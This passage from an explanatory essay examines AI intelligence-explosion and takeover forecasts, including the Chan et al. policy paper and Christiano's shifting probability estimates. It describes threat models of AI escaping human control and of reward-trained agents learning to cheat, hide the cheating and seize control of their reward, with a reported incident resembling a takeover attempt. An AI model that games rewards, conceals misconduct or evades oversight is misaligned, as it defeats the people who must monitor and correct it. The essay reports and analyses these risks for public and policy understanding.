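Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz joined Alan Chan and others in writing the paper on automated AI research. Its calculations support the view that an explosion is possible. Its main purpose was to tell governments what to do about one.

Chan and colleagues grant that an intelligence explosion could bring AI's benefits much sooner, including unprecedented breakthroughs in science and industry, but they also describe three kinds of risk.

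The first is that dangerous inventions could arrive faster than society can adapt. Their examples are pandemics that someone starts with AI's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the loss of many jobs at once. None of these requires an AI to have goals of its own.

The second danger is loss of control. People might have little or no oversight of automated research, and a superintelligence it produced could permanently escape their control and marginalize humanity. Yudkowsky and Christiano have written more about this danger than any other. Chan and colleagues do not treat it as certain.

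The third concerns power. If one company automates its research three months before its rival, and automation makes progress ten times faster, then by the time the rival automates, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Such a lead could be decisive, and whoever held it could override courts, parliaments or other countries. Even the prospect could be dangerous, because a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack first. Solving alignment would not remove this risk, and could increase it, because an obedient superintelligence is more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

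Chan and colleagues want governments to give priority to three things:

- **Finding out what is happening.** Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they spend their research money, and whether AI makes important research decisions.
- **Being able to steer or stop it.** Governments could set safety requirements and a speed limit, keep automated research on networks cut off from the internet, and build the means to shut down dangerous experiments. They could also prepare ways to verify an international agreement, and make clear in advance what would provoke retaliation, so that nobody starts a war by mistake.
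- **Preparing society.** This includes making sure that AI follows the law, helping citizens and branches of government to detect and contest harmful uses, and writing emergency plans for attacks, mass unemployment and loss of control.

They admit that an explosion is far from certain, but they argue for acting early. Bradley Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), a report for Axios, quotes their reason: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." A government that waits for proof might not get it until a year's worth of advances is arriving every few weeks.

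The argument for the first priority is strong, since governments can collect information cheaply and it remains useful if no explosion comes. A speed limit is a harder choice, because it would delay the benefits too, and a government that set one on weak evidence could do harm. The information collected would help governments decide whether to set one.

### What Christiano's numbers refer to

Christiano's change of tone drew attention because he had spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's more extreme claims. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longtime believer that AI would take off gradually and that people would make it safe. On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026),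 he said that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Over the next ten weeks, news reports attributed a confusing series of numbers to him. They answer different questions.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | What it is an estimate of | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | All things considered |
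| November 9 | About 50% | An AI takeover, with no date | Companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way. |
| November lectures | "Maybe 20%" within one year | Misaligned AI prevents a listener from living normally | All things considered |
| November 16 | "More like" 10% than 1% within one year | Loss of control | All things considered |
| November 16 | About one in three within one year | Superintelligence | Companies do not slow down. |

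Christiano gave the 50 percent figure in the first of three lectures in Toronto, part of a series organized with Hinton. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces the lecture, in which he compares the odds of a takeover to a coin flip, but only if companies take the most reckless path. He hopes the actual probability is much lower, because he does not expect them to take it. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as much success as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would still call it a takeover if nobody did.

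The 20 percent figure appears in Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on the website Futurism. The figure covers more than loss of control, so it does not necessarily mean that Christiano's estimate had risen fivefold from 4 percent in September. It includes people whose lives AI disrupts through "collateral damage," such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power stations for months. Dir.bg also wrongly reports that Christiano offered no specific scenario for a catastrophe. He devoted much of his second lecture to one.

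The closest comparison to Christiano's September estimate of 4 percent comes from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." The remark shows that he was more worried than in September, but not by how much, because his September estimate was already closer to 10 percent than to 1 by ratio. Ten is two and a half times four, while four is four times one.

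His November figures roughly agree with one another. A one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present path, and an even chance that it then takes control, give a risk of about 17 percent for the year. He told Patel that the risk would be significantly higher than 10 percent if companies moved at full speed. The overall figure should be lower, since companies might take precautions. On the other hand, his September estimate already implied that the danger would grow, because a 4 percent risk in the first year and 15 percent over three years leave about 6 percent for each of the other two.

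In September he called such figures a way of stating his subjective beliefs, and in the Toronto lecture he said that nobody had a quantitative model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate them. Some of this caution was lost as the numbers spread. On November 11, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, Hinton said he was terrified to hear that a takeover could happen within 18 months, and that he would repeat this to a group of government leaders that Friday. Christiano had called the risk over the next 6 to 18 months "material," which does not mean he expected a takeover in that time.

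### What changed Christiano's mind

In September, Christiano relied on two arguments. The first was that AI might soon do all the research at AI companies. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano guessed it would take anywhere from several months to several years. He thought that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they had since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

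The second argument was that companies reward AI agents for high scores in training, which could teach them to want high scores above all. Such an agent would have a reason to cheat, to hide the cheating, and eventually to take control of whatever determines its score. Christiano said in Toronto that when companies punish cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or want complete control.

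Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's fears, points out several ways that a similar incident with a much more capable model could end well. The AI might get its reward and lose interest, decide that the risk was too great, or make a mistake that people noticed in time. He suspects that one of the main reasons many people are not alarmed is that they do not believe such an incident could grow into a takeover.

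A burst of results in mathematics and computer science was one of two more pieces of evidence that shifted Christiano's view between September and November. The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), and he said that much progress would have made for a very productive decade. In his second lecture he called this a "warning shot" and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning.

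BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the board member acknowledged that machine learning is messier than the other field and depends more on computing power, but said it also receives far more money and attention.

Greenblatt's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much limited computing power might slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that only thousands of people now do the most advanced AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. If research labor grew a thousandfold while computing power stayed the same, the formula implies that progress would become about 45 times faster (1,000^0.55). Nobody has tested the formula on such a large change, and it may well be wrong there. But a shortage of computing power would have to slow progress much more than the formula implies to rule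 out something like October's burst of mathematics.

The other piece of evidence was METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Christiano called this a large update. Mowshowitz thought METR had found what anyone following the public evidence would have expected. The two reactions are compatible because the report mainly removed the suspicion that the companies were exaggerating. But DeepMind had reported in October that its progress was steady, and Christiano's odds of one in three depend heavily on whether Anthropic or DeepMind is more representative of the industry.

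Christiano wants companies to pause research that makes their most advanced models more capable until their security and alignment methods have caught up. He is especially worried about theft. If a company stopped because a new model was dangerous, but someone stole the model, the company would face a less cautious rival with the same system. Stopping would then be too risky. He therefore thinks companies should slow down while the models are still manageable, so that they can stop later.

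### Whether anyone can know such probabilities

In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the people who offer these probabilities have no special knowledge to base them on. They had explained in their 2024 essay that an insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from millions of past drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth from well-tested physics. People who estimate the risk of extinction by AI have neither kind of evidence, and expressing a judgment as a percentage does not make it more accurate.

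Christiano accepts nearly all of this, as his Toronto lecture shows, and so does Hinton. Hinton has said on CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess," and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has called the figures gut feelings. The disagreement is over whether a guess by a well-informed person deserves any weight.

An expert's opinion probably deserves some weight on questions where the expert has relevant experience. Researchers at AI companies can see how much of their work AI already does, so their forecasts of automation deserve more weight than a stranger's. However, a Princeton-led study that Reuters cites found that leading agents could carry out engineering tasks but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. The researchers' forecasts of extinction also depend on guesses about how superintelligent machines would behave and whether people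 could resist them, and they have little more evidence about those questions than anyone else.

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of AI systems, objected that claims like these cannot be falsified. She is very nearly right about extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk over ten years at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the result favors the second forecast only slightly, because the first gave survival a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99.9 percent.

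The objection is weaker against forecasts of the steps that would lead there. Christiano gives superintelligence within a year a chance of about one in three if companies do not slow down. Suppose they do not slow down, and a doubter puts the chance at 1 percent. If superintelligence has arrived by November 2027, Christiano will have given that outcome about 33 times the probability the doubter did. If it has not, the doubter will have given that outcome about 1.5 times the probability Christiano did. One such result against Christiano would not settle much, but several in a row would.

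Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the short term, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. His view counts more against Hubinger's estimate than against Christiano's, which concerns a takeover that would not have to kill everyone.

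The economist Tyler Cowen asks the pessimists why they don't bet against the stock market. They can easily answer that a bet on the end of the world pays off when the winner can no longer spend the money. Interest rates are harder for them to explain. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year of not being alive to be repaid should want $111 next year for lending $100 now, just to make up for that risk. If most lenders believed this, interest rates would be far higher than they are. Shapira, who thinks doom is likely, labels interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me" in his program notes. The argument shows that investors in general do not expect a catastrophe soon, but they could be wrong, and they may have given the matter much less thought than Christiano has.

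### Making decisions with poor estimates

The best reply to the critics is that people have to decide what to do anyway, and any decision implies an estimate. A government that refuses to pay for a safeguard is acting as if the danger were too small to justify the cost, even if no one writes down a number. When a guess is stated, other people can at least see what it is based on and argue with it.

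How accurate an estimate of extinction risk needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose that placing inspectors in AI companies costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth. If the risk is 10 percent, the inspectors save an average of 83 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. If it is only 0.01 percent, they save an average of 83,000, at about $12,000 each, which is far less than rich countries routinely spend to save a life. The inspectors are worth the money at either estimate, so this decision doesn't depend on which is right.

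Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development would halve the risk of extinction, but AI could otherwise have prevented a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths each year. The halt would then lead to 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the halt would save 415 million people on average. If the risk is 1 percent, it would save only about 42 million and do more harm than good. It breaks even at a risk of about 1.5 percent. Counting future generations would favor the halt at a much lower risk. If only people alive today count, the decision depends on whether the risk is closer to 1 or 10 percent, and the critics are right that nobody knows which.

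Narayanan and Kapoor also object to such calculations because, when everyone's life is at stake, even a tiny, invented probability can seem to justify almost any measure. That is a good reason to estimate what a measure might make worse as well. Inspectors could leak secrets that help a reckless competitor, and a halt that only some countries obeyed could give the lead to the others. In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor preferred policies that would help across many possible futures, including better reporting of what AI systems do and where they fail. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion far more seriously, also put reporting first on their list.
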